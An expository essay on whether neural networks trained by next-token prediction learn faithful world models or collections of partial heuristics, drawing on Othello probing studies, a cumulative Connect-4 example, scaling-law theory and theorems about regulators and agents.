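# Do neural networks need faithful world models to predict well, or will many partial rules do?

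## What a network has to know in order to predict

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training tunes those numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The networks behind chatbots learned mostly by predicting the next word in stretches of text. Researchers disagree about whether doing this well requires a model of the things the text is about or only a large stock of rules that usually give the right answer. The idea of an inner model predates these networks. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting.

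The disagreement is easiest to see in the board game Othello, where two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and it then produced a legal next move almost every time. Training may have rebuilt the board inside the network, with some internal numbers representing the contents of each square, or the network may have learned only rules of thumb about which moves tend to be legal after which others. Either would explain the legal moves, so researchers have to look inside the network or test it on unusual games to find out.

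The training task for both text and game records is next-token prediction. A token is one symbol of a sequence, such as a word or a move. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Most language models are transformers, which process all the earlier tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. The numbers the layers compute for a particular input are called the network's activations.

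The generative process is whatever produces the data, such as the rules of a game, a street network, or a law of motion. Its state is the set of facts at one moment that determine what can happen next. In Othello, the state is the position on the board and whose turn it is.

### Two accounts of good prediction

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the best-known case for expecting networks to form an inner model of the world. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that compressing the statistics of text requires understanding what in the world creates them, which for text written by people includes their thoughts, feelings and ideas.

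Ilya Sutskever made the same claim that month in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA. He said that a network trained on text learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", a phrase that appears in both the edited transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) and NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). He added that more accurate prediction brings higher fidelity, meaning a closer match between the states and transitions inside the network and those of the process that generated the text. His example was predicting the next word on the last page of a detective novel, where that word is the culprit's name.

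The example fits a predictor that makes no avoidable mistakes, but training only lowers the average error over all tokens. The culprit's name is one word in a long book, and a network can predict most of the other words tolerably from grammar, habit and the preceding paragraph. Whether it needs to understand the plot therefore depends heavily on how accurate its predictions must be. Sutskever was more cautious in a talk at Stanford a few weeks later, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), where he said "we want understanding, but we can optimize prediction". On that reading, prediction is a measurable stand-in for understanding, and a network could improve at prediction without understanding more. In a later interview with Patel (2025), he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", though he still described their training text as the world projected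 onto text by people.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, sets a demanding standard for world models, defining them as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture causal structure and yield predictions. A list of stored cases would not qualify because it is not compressed. A simulatable model can be run forward to situations that have not happened yet, and a causal one can predict what would change if part of the situation were different.

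She contrasts this with a heuristic, a rule that covers only some inputs or is right only most of the time. One network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers happened to appear with malignant lesions in its training data. Another network played the video game Breakout skilfully until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Both networks worked on familiar inputs but failed out of distribution, meaning on inputs unlike those in training.

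A network with millions of adjustable numbers can hold a very large number of such rules. A bag of heuristics is a collection of them whose contributions add up to an output, with no single general procedure behind them. Quanta compares the result to the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man feels one part of the animal and takes it for a snake, a tree or a rope. By this account, researchers who look for a coherent world model inside a language model find a collection of separate heuristics. Such rules can still produce accurate output. The magazine's example is a network that gives nearly perfect taxi directions in Manhattan without, according to the magazine, a coherent street map, though the network is not robust when something changes.

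A network can have both a world model and a bag of heuristics, because "model" often describes what the network represents and "bag" describes how it computes that representation. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the 2024 report that made the phrase familiar, started from evidence that the Othello network represents the board and uses that representation. It argued that the network assembles this accurate board from many local rules, and left open the possibility that a single compact algorithm exists alongside them. Quanta is therefore too quick to present the bag as what networks have "instead of" world models.

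### Three questions and a lamp

One can ask whether a network represents the state, whether its output depends on that representation, and whether it computes the state by a general procedure or by many local rules. The answers can differ even in an example as simple as a lamp with a push button.

Suppose a lamp has a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp starts off, and a record of six moments shows P for a press and N for no press. The network has to predict whether the next entry reads "on" or "off". The state is whether the lamp is lit, and it is lit exactly when the number of presses is odd. Suppose also that all 64 possible records are equally common.

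A network could have one activation that stands for the lamp. It flips this activation at every P as it reads the record, and its output copies the activation. This network represents the state, uses it, and computes it by a procedure that would work just as well for a record of six hundred moments.

A network could instead replace the procedure with seven separate rules, one for each number of presses from zero to six. For example, one rule says the lamp is on after exactly three presses, and another says it is off after exactly four. The rules set the same activation, and the output copies it as before. This network also represents the lamp and uses the representation, and it makes no errors on six-moment records. But no rule applies to a record with seven presses. The network could also do well in training without all seven rules, because the rules for two, three and four presses cover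 50 of the 64 records. The rules for one and five presses cover another 12, and the rules for zero and six cover the last 2.

Suppose next that the lamp activation is still there and perfectly accurate, but it has no effect on the output because the network looks up the answer in a stored list of all 64 records. And if the records came from a room where the lamp ended up lit 95 times in 100, a network that always answered "on" would be right 95% of the time without representing anything.

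It is harder to tell a general procedure from a collection of rules than the example suggests. A single rule, "on for odd counts, off for even ones", generates all seven rules. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raised this objection to the report. A fast parallel circuit, even one that adds two numbers correctly, consists of simple local operations, none of which looks like an algorithm on its own. The commenter argued that if a short description generates the whole list of rules, the list may be a general algorithm carried out in parallel. Transformers have a fixed number of layers, so they have to do much of their work in parallel. Finding many local rules inside one is therefore weaker evidence against a general procedure than it first appears. Testing the network on inputs outside the training range helps distinguish the two, but it can also fail there because its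 fixed size leaves no room for a longer problem.

### Reading activations and editing them

To find out whether a network represents a state, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state from the network's activations alone. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the true state, record the activations, train the probe on them, and test it on new inputs. They prefer linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations and compare the results. The probe has to combine many activations because a network rarely represents a fact with a single activation. Networks often store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, and the features then partly overlap and interfere with each other.

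Restricting the probe to weighted sums guards against the probe computing the state itself. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains that if the activations held only a compressed copy of the input, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to unpack the input and compute the state from it. The experimenter would then wrongly credit the network with that computation. In the lamp example, a probe with its own hidden layer could learn to tell odd counts from even ones using only a copy of the six entries, but a linear probe could not, because no weighted sum of the entries separates the two.

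A successful linear probe shows only that the information is present in an accessible form. A probe would score 100% on the network with the idle lamp activation, even though the output doesn't depend on that activation. To learn whether the output depends on a representation, researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads a different state, then check whether the output changes to match. For example, in 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

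A result like this is good evidence that the network uses the represented fact to produce the aspect of the output that changed. The unit controlled the review's tone but generally did not determine the next character. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because a transformer may write the same fact at several layers and read it at several others, so an edit at one layer can miss the copy that matters. With superposition, an edit may also disturb neighbouring features. Even a successful intervention does not show how the network arrived at the state. Flipping the lamp activation changes the answer in the same way whether the network uses the flipping procedure or the seven rules.

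### A formal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned this laboratory practice into a definition. Let W be the world and X the network's input, and let an observation function α carry the one to the other: events in the lamp's room go in, a record of Ps and Ns comes out. Cut the network in two at some layer. The first part, f₁, takes the input to the activations Z, and the second part, f₂, takes Z to the output Y. The activations contain a world model M if there are a function g from Z to M and a function φ from W to M such that, for every state of affairs w,

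φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

One can get the same M by looking at the world directly or by probing the network, which saw only the record. Both g and φ have to be simple; for instance, g might be a linear map and φ something a person can readily describe. Without that restriction any network would qualify, because one could call the output of any function of its activations a model. In practice the equation only has to hold to a good approximation.

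Further conditions exclude trivial cases. Li and colleagues call the model *learned* only if no equally simple function computes M directly from the input. Simple counts of which words occur near one another contain a rough linear map of countries and their capitals, for example, so finding geography in a language model's activations does not prove that the network learned it in this sense. Similarly, Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity from a physical system with n variables contain a smoothly distorted image of the entire system. The model is *emergent* if no simple function computes M from the output either. The lamp example fails this condition because a network that must output "on" or "off" can hardly avoid representing the lamp's state. The model is *causal* if M determines some varying aspect of the output, as the sentiment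 unit determined tone.

These conditions cover whether the network represents the state and whether the representation matters, but not how f₁ computes it. Both the lamp network with seven rules and the one that flips therefore meet them. Perfect prediction is not enough. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions from a table of move sequences, and say it would be unhelpful to credit the program with a model of the game.

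Their standard is also weaker than Mitchell's in one respect, since they ask only for the current state and leave the effects of actions to later work. Some disputes about whether a network "has a world model" are disputes between such standards. The usage that fits most of the experiments lies in between: a world model is an internal representation of the states of a process and of how they change, which the network uses to produce its output. (Reinforcement learning, where programs learn by acting, has another usage. In Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) the term means a separate network that engineers train to imitate an environment, so nobody has to search for it.)

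### Between a complete model and a bag

A complete model and a bag of heuristics are the two ends of a range. Mitchell illustrates the range with four ways of representing the solar system, taken from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A look-up table answers only the questions stored in it. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, an orrery with moving parts also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can calculate how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Mitchell places some of what language models do at the level of maps and perhaps orreries, but knows of little evidence that they contain simulators.

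Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise treats understanding as a matter of degree, from pure memorisation to a compact model that holds up across a wide range of conditions. He hypothesises that trained networks usually end up in between, with competence spread over fragments that are each reliable locally. Li and colleagues also allow for mixtures. When their equation holds only approximately, the world model explains part of the network's behaviour and heuristics may explain the rest.

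*The Heuristics Hypothesis* (2024), a forum post, argues that heuristics are the basic unit of explanation in neural networks. It defines them as local, simple and interpretable functions and suggests that world models themselves consist of them. It also concedes that almost any computation can be broken down this way, given enough heuristics. Calling a network a bag of heuristics is therefore informative only once we say how many rules there are, how much each covers, and what the network does when none applies. In the lamp example, the last two rules improved the network on 2 of 64 records. Training favors a more faithful model only through such improvements, which can become very small long before the model is complete.

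## A disc-dropping game: predicting almost perfectly without tracking the board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, invented a game in which knowing the board almost never helps to predict the next move. They call it cumulative Connect-4, after Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into an upright grid and try to line up four. The grid has seven columns and n rows. Players may drop a disc into any column that still has room, and four in a row does not end the game, so play continues until the grid is full after 7n moves. The record of a game is a list of 7n column numbers from 1 to 7, one per move. The state is the number of discs in each column, because these counts determine which moves are legal now and later.

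A predictor that gives each column a probability of 1/7 at every move has no representation of the board and ignores the record, yet every move it might predict is legal as long as no column is full. Each column can hold from 0 to n discs, so there are (n + 1)⁷ possible states, and n⁷ of them have no full column. When n = 1000, those are (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of all states. A common test of networks trained on game records is to check how often their top prediction is a legal move, and this predictor looks almost perfect on it.

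The 99.3% counts every state once, including lopsided boards that rarely occur in play. If players choose at random among the open columns, the columns fill at about the same pace, and the first one is full roughly 300 moves before the end of a 7,000-move game, so about 4% of positions have a full column. Even so, a column picked without checking the board is legal on about 98.5% of moves.

### What the board is worth

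Next-token training lowers the loss, which does not count illegal moves. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, measured in nats. While all seven columns are open and players choose at random, the best possible prediction gives each column a probability of 1/7, for a loss of ln 7 = 1.946 nats. Once one column is full, a predictor that tracks the board divides its probability equally among the other six, for a loss of ln 6 = 1.792 nats. A predictor that still gives every column 1/7 stays at 1.946 nats because a seventh of its probability goes to the full column.

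Knowing the board therefore reduces the expected loss in that position by ln(7/6) = 0.154 nats. If such positions make up 1% of the total, it reduces the average loss by about 0.0015 nats per move, less than a thousandth of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have.

Knowing the board helps more than that when play is random, because several columns are often full near the end. When only one is open, a predictor that knows this can name the move with certainty. Overall, knowing which columns are full lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats per move, a little over 1% of the total. On a board a hundred times taller, the reduction would be about a tenth as large. A network trained on these games would therefore get almost all of the available improvement from learning that the seven columns are equally likely, and very little from learning to count the discs in each column.

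### Why later rules earn less

The same accounting works for any kind of sequence. The excess loss of a network, meaning its loss above that of a perfect predictor, is

excess loss = Σ P(c) · D(c),

where the sum runs over all contexts c, P(c) is how often the context occurs, and D(c) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the next token and the network's. The divergence is the average number of nats lost in that context by using the network's probabilities instead of the true ones. A mistake in a rare context gets a small weight, and so does a mistake that barely changes the probabilities.

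Suppose a network does not distinguish two states and gives both the same prediction, the average of the two correct ones weighted by how often each state occurs. Its loss rises by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats times the states' combined frequency. If the two states together occur once in 10,000 tokens, the increase is at most 0.00007 nats per token.

That bound depends on the network hedging its predictions. The divergence has no upper limit, and a rule that gives zero probability to something that then happens has an infinite loss. A rule that is right 99 times in 100 therefore adds little loss only if the network leaves about 1% of the probability for the exceptions. Training on this loss penalizes overconfident heuristics much more than calibrated ones.

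*Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) proves a theorem that extends the argument to processes with hidden states. Let I be the information that the past of a sequence carries about its future. A predictor that uses only the most recent I/ε symbols has an expected divergence of ε from the best possible predictor, which is given the process and the entire past. This is because the past contains only I nats of useful information, so the average benefit of looking further back must shrink as the window grows.

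A hidden Markov model moves at random among n hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. For such a process, I is at most ln n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,024 hidden states. A window of about 70 symbols then brings the predictor within 0.1 nats of the optimum, and about 700 symbols bring it within 0.01. The predictor can be a table of which symbols have followed which windows, and it never has to infer the hidden state. But reducing the error tenfold takes a window ten times as long, and the paper proves that for some processes no shorter window is enough.

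One can turn this into a formula for a bag of heuristics. Rank the rules a network could learn by how much each one lowers the loss, and suppose that the k-th most useful rule contributes in proportion to k^−(1+a), for some positive number a. After the network has learned the first n rules, the loss still to be removed is the sum of the remaining contributions, which an integral approximates:

Σ_{k>n} k^−(1+a) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(1+a) dk = n^−a / a.

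With a = 0.5, the remaining avoidable loss falls as one over the square root of the number of rules, so using 100 times as many rules cuts it tenfold. The first rule removes 38% of the initial avoidable loss. About 7.6% is left after 100 rules and about 0.77% after 10,000, at which point the next rule would remove less than a millionth of the initial avoidable loss.

The result depends on the assumed power law. If only twenty rules mattered and all were equally useful, the last would help as much as the first. Whether language is more like the power law or the twenty rules is an empirical question.

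### The quantization model and later tests

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory of training on this calculation. Researchers already knew that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size and of the amount of training data. Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn discrete units, which they called quanta, such as retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. In their theory, a network either has a quantum or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful quanta first, and these frequencies follow a power law like the one above.

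If every quantum uses the same number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), a network with N parameters can hold a number of quanta proportional to N, and its excess loss falls as N^−a. The loss falls more slowly with data. If learning a quantum takes some fixed number of examples, a network trained on D examples can learn only the quanta that appear in at least that many of them, and its excess loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 0.5, making the network 100 times larger cuts the excess loss 10-fold, while using 100 times more data cuts it only 4.6-fold.

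A quantum can be a complete procedure, such as addition, rather than a heuristic. Michaud and colleagues argue that predicting text well requires many of the computations that produced it. Their theory therefore supports the claim that returns diminish, but it doesn't show that quanta are partial rules.

They first tested it on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even, which is the same problem as the lamp with the push button. Other bits indicated the subtask. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask dropped suddenly, but the average over all of them fell smoothly, as the theory predicted for data with this structure.

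The results for language were less clear. Michaud and colleagues evaluated Pythia, a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of text. For the six smaller models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so halving it would take roughly 4,000 times as many parameters. They excluded the largest model from this measurement because it did not fit the curve. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They interpreted the latter tokens as depending on many quanta at once, but acknowledged that learning might instead be a smooth process with no discrete units.

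They also tried to count the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped together tokens whose loss would fall with similar changes to the parameters. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the two slopes are compatible, but it is also larger than 0.08, the number being tested. Taken literally, a slope of −1.24 would mean that eighteen times as many parameters halve the loss, so the measurement can hardly distinguish very steep diminishing returns from mild ones.

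Later work has kept the general picture but disputed the details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantization model predicts a larger loss exponent for network size than for training steps. It proposes a domino model instead, in which the network learns skills one after another, so learning n skills takes time proportional to n. The two exponents are then equal, which seems closer to published results. However, the paper does not claim that the domino model fully describes scaling. If the frequency of the k-th skill falls as 1/k, both models give an exponent of zero for network size, which clearly disagrees with observations. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a joint law for parameters and data from the quantization model. In that derivation, repeating the same text teaches no new rare skills, so a network short of fresh data runs out of rare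 skills to learn even if it has room for more.

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the idea that units are either learned or not. The networks in that study gradually built internal features while their performance was still poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Training can evidently assemble the parts of a procedure before the procedure improves performance. Diminishing returns still describe average loss well, but a network may still learn something that brings only a small immediate gain.

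### Perfect prediction and nearly perfect prediction

Sutskever argues that good enough prediction requires learning the process behind the data. This is correct in the limit, at least for processes with finitely many states. Vafa and colleagues model such a process as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and token. Illegal tokens lead to a reject state with no way out. Cumulative Connect-4 and Othello are both automata of this kind.

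In their terms, a network recovers the automaton if, after any legal sequence, it can generate all the legal continuations and no others. It makes exact next-token predictions if, after any legal sequence, it gives positive probability to every legal token and zero to every illegal one. Their Proposition 2.3 states that the two conditions are equivalent.

If the network and the automaton allow the same next tokens at every point, they also allow the same sequences. This is because a continuation is legal exactly when each of its tokens is legal where it occurs, and the network can generate it exactly when it gives each of those tokens a positive probability. The converse holds because a single token is a sequence of length one.

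The proposition is weaker than it may appear. It concerns only which tokens get positive probability, not how much probability each one gets. Real networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which a token counts as excluded. Recovery in this sense also depends only on the output. An enormous table listing the legal moves after every possible record would recover cumulative Connect-4, though it would be no more of a model than the tic-tac-toe table.

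The result depends on prediction being exact, because a network can predict almost perfectly and still be far from recovering the board. The uniform predictor is wrong about which moves are legal in only 0.7% of states, but it does not distinguish between any two boards.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, explains how this can happen. Two sequences are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. A finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences if and only if there are finitely many groups of equivalent sequences, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group. So for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this continuation is short.

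For example, compare an empty board of 1,000 rows with one that has a single disc in the first column. Both allow all seven moves. The shortest continuation that separates them is 1,000 discs dropped into the first column, because the last disc is legal only on the board that started empty. A test that looks one move ahead, or even 900 moves ahead, finds no difference.

Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill–Nerode interior of two states as the continuations that are legal from both. The boundary consists of the continuations that are legal from one state and become illegal from the other only at their last token. As an example, they show two boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence in this pair's boundary has 4 moves and the longest has 30. They report that about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish the boards. That figure must be a mistake, because seven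 columns allow only 7²⁹, or about 3.2 × 10²⁴, sequences of that length. The interior is still far larger than any test could cover.

A large interior lets a network merge two states with little loss of average accuracy. Detecting the merger requires testing the network on the boundary, and Vafa and colleagues built their compression and distinction metrics to do this. The uniform predictor identifies none of the sequences that separate any pair of boards.

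### Errors that accumulate

Average accuracy per token may be a poor measure of how useful a predictor is for generating long sequences. If each move is right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, a sequence of 100 moves has no errors with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the best-known version of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who used it to claim that models which generate text one token at a time are doomed on long outputs. If he is right, the last fraction of a percent of accuracy matters a great deal, and partial rules are much worse than their average loss suggests.

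Cumulative Connect-4 supports the conclusion, though for a different reason. When the uniform predictor plays both sides on the 1,000-row board, it makes no errors for about the first 6,700 moves. If its errors were independent and occurred at its average rate, half of all games would contain an illegal move within 50 moves. Then a column fills up, and the predictor usually makes an illegal move soon afterwards. It can finish a legal game only if it happens to drop exactly 1,000 discs into each column, which has a probability of about one in a hundred billion. A predictor can therefore choose legal moves more than 98% of the time in ordinary games and still almost never complete a legal game itself.

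Arbuzov and colleagues argue that errors in language are also unevenly distributed. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended substantially on distant context. If only those tokens were at risk, with an error rate of 1% each, a 100-token passage would be free of errors 91% of the time, compared with 37% if every token were at risk. By their own account, this is a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark. In the same measurement, performance on practical tasks correlated closely with a model's loss on those few tokens and hardly at all with its loss on the rest. A network could therefore have a low average loss while doing badly on the tokens that matter most.

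Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked at the same arithmetic from the other end. If each step succeeds with a constant probability p and no one corrects mistakes, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p.

With 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of getting through 69 steps without an error, and with 99.9% accuracy, 693 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the typical error-free run ten times longer, however small the error rate already was. But each extra rule adds less than the one before. If the error rate falls as one over the square root of the number of rules, making the run ten times longer takes a hundred times as many rules.

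In one experiment, language models had to keep track of a running total. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its value in a list that it could see, and added that value to the total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Without intermediate reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models went considerably more turns before making a mistake, although they were hardly more accurate on the first turn.

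Accuracy per step also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of earlier turns and found that the models then made more errors, so it was too optimistic to assume that errors at different steps were independent. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models trained to reason at length before answering were not affected by the earlier mistakes. Predicting one token at a time therefore does not make these failures inevitable.

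During next-token training, the network predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, so an error at one position does not affect the next. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its tokens. A distinction that lowers the loss by 0.0015 nats per move therefore lowers it by 0.15 nats over 100 moves, which is the same small share of the total. The accumulation of errors is a good reason to want a faithful model, but next-token training does not penalize it.

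### The cost of a complete model

We have so far compared rules by how much they lower the loss and mostly ignored how complex they are. A complete model can be simpler than a large set of heuristics. Cumulative Connect-4 has about 10²¹ states on the board of 1,000 rows, but a program can handle all of them with seven counters and a check for whether any counter has reached 1,000. Michaud and colleagues similarly argue that when text contains sums such as 2534 + 7261, memorising the answers becomes very inefficient compared with learning to add once the numbers are large enough.

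The short-memory predictor also has this problem. For the process with 1,024 hidden states and two visible symbols, a window of 70 symbols can hold about 10²¹ different sequences, while the full model needs a table of roughly a million transition probabilities. Partial rules did well in the theorem because it measured their accuracy and ignored the memory needed to store them.

Suppose a network has room for 100 heuristics, and a general procedure would take up as much room as 60 of them. With a = 0.5, the 100 heuristics leave 7.6% of the avoidable loss, whereas the procedure leaves none. A learner that is short of room should therefore choose the procedure. Michaud and colleagues assumed that every quantum takes up the same amount of room, so their calculation cannot represent this choice. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the quantization model by letting different tasks take up different amounts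 of room, and uses the extended model to explain why network designs that can express more kinds of computation improve faster with scale. The paper assumes the quantization model and does not test it. But the extension shows that the room a procedure takes up depends on the network that runs it, so a procedure that a programmer can write in three lines may take up much of a transformer.

Even small gains can justify a complete model if the training set is large. One way to balance simplicity against accuracy is to choose the rule that minimizes the sum of its own length and the length of the data encoded using it. In random play, counting the discs shortens the encoded data by about 160 nats, or 230 bits, per game. If the counting rule took 10,000 bits to write down, the total reduction would exceed the rule's length in fewer than 50 games.

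But training does not do this calculation. Large networks often have room for both the heuristics and the procedure, and the loss does not directly penalise them for using more of their capacity. Whether they learn the compact solution depends on their inductive bias, the kind of function a learner tends to settle on when several fit the data. The order of learning also matters. A network that has already learned the 100 most useful heuristics can gain only the remaining 7.6% by adding the general procedure, so the pressure to learn the procedure weakens as the heuristics improve. Some further pressure, such as a penalty on large parameters, may then be needed to make the network give up rules that already work. Small networks trained on arithmetic have switched from memorised answers to a compact algorithm, so a good bag of heuristics does not always prevent a complete model from forming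 later.

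## Hidden states and long goals: when good performance does require a model

Partial rules do well when the only measure is average accuracy on the next symbol. Several theorems show that other tasks are harder without a model, such as keeping a system steady, coping with changes in the environment, or reaching distant goals. Each theorem defines "model" differently, and some of the definitions are very easy to satisfy.

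### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator whose responses combine with the state of a system to determine an outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The regulator is the relevant part of the hunter's brain, the system includes the bird and the gun, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

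Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome that they jointly determine. The states occur with fixed probabilities. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z).

The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in a way that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes in a way that leads to z₂. It could lower the entropy by shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common, which is impossible if it was optimal. So all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome, and we can delete all but one of them without changing the result. This leaves a function from states to responses, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They acknowledge that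 other optimal regulators might not be models, but describe those as unnecessarily complex.

The function can discard almost all information about the system. If one setting of a heater keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather, the simplest optimal regulator always chooses that setting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that such a constant function would count as a model under the theorem. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success in the ordinary sense, because a heater that always fails to stop the pipes from freezing has a perfectly predictable outcome.

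John Wentworth also objected in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so a regulator that merely copies the state to its output would qualify. Giving the regulator other data that determine the state fixes this, but the theorem then shows only that the regulator behaves like one that first reconstructs the state. It may not reconstruct the state internally. Another critic called the main result correct but trivial in *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022).

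Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having one. But because this interpretation is always available, it can't help us tell a network with a world model from one with a bag of heuristics.

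Wentworth also proved a stronger theorem, in which data arrive in two batches. The regulator keeps only a summary M of the first batch, X. A second batch, Y, then determines the regulator's task, and the regulator has to respond using only M and Y. Suppose the regulator always responds optimally, M contains as little information as possible, and the possible tasks are varied enough. Then M must be equivalent to P(S|X), the probabilities of the system's states given the first batch.

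If two versions of X give the same probabilities, they have the same best responses, so the smallest possible M does not distinguish them. If they give different probabilities, at least one task calls for different responses, so M has to distinguish them. Similarly, a traveller who must return a map before learning her destination has to remember the layout of the town. A list of turns would have been enough if she had known the destination.

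### Adapting to changes in the environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must know to keep performing well after its environment changes. The environment consists of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of them, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of its own policy. A change is an intervention on the variables, such as fixing one at a particular value or shifting all its values by the same amount.

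For example, patient records could look identical whether infection causes fever or fever causes infection, so a predictor trained on them can accurately predict infection from fever without representing which causes which. Now suppose every patient takes a drug that removes the fever. The number of infections will stay the same if infection causes fever, but fall if fever causes infection. A predictor that remains accurate after this change in both cases must reflect the causal direction.

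Richens and Everitt generalise this. If an agent makes optimal decisions under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility, except in finely tuned cases. To prove this, they gradually change the mixture of interventions and work out the probabilities from the points where the agent switches decisions. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

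The theorem covers tasks where the agent's decision does not affect the environment, including classification and regression, so it can apply to a pure predictor. But the predictor has to do well under a very large family of interventions, with a policy suited to each. Low loss on text from the same source as the training data does not show that it can.

### Reaching distant goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues instead concerns changes in an agent's goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P_ss′(a), and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an approximation of all these transition probabilities.

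A goal is a list of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest list. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer, for example. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

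|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a robot opens a stiff door on 70% of its pushes. We give it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can take action A first and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or take action B first and then have the door open more than k times. We can tell from the first action which alternative the robot is pursuing, without watching the pushes.

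When k is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, so a perfect agent chooses that alternative. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so it switches to the other one. The switch at k = 7 gives an estimate of 7/10. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and result recovers all the transition probabilities.

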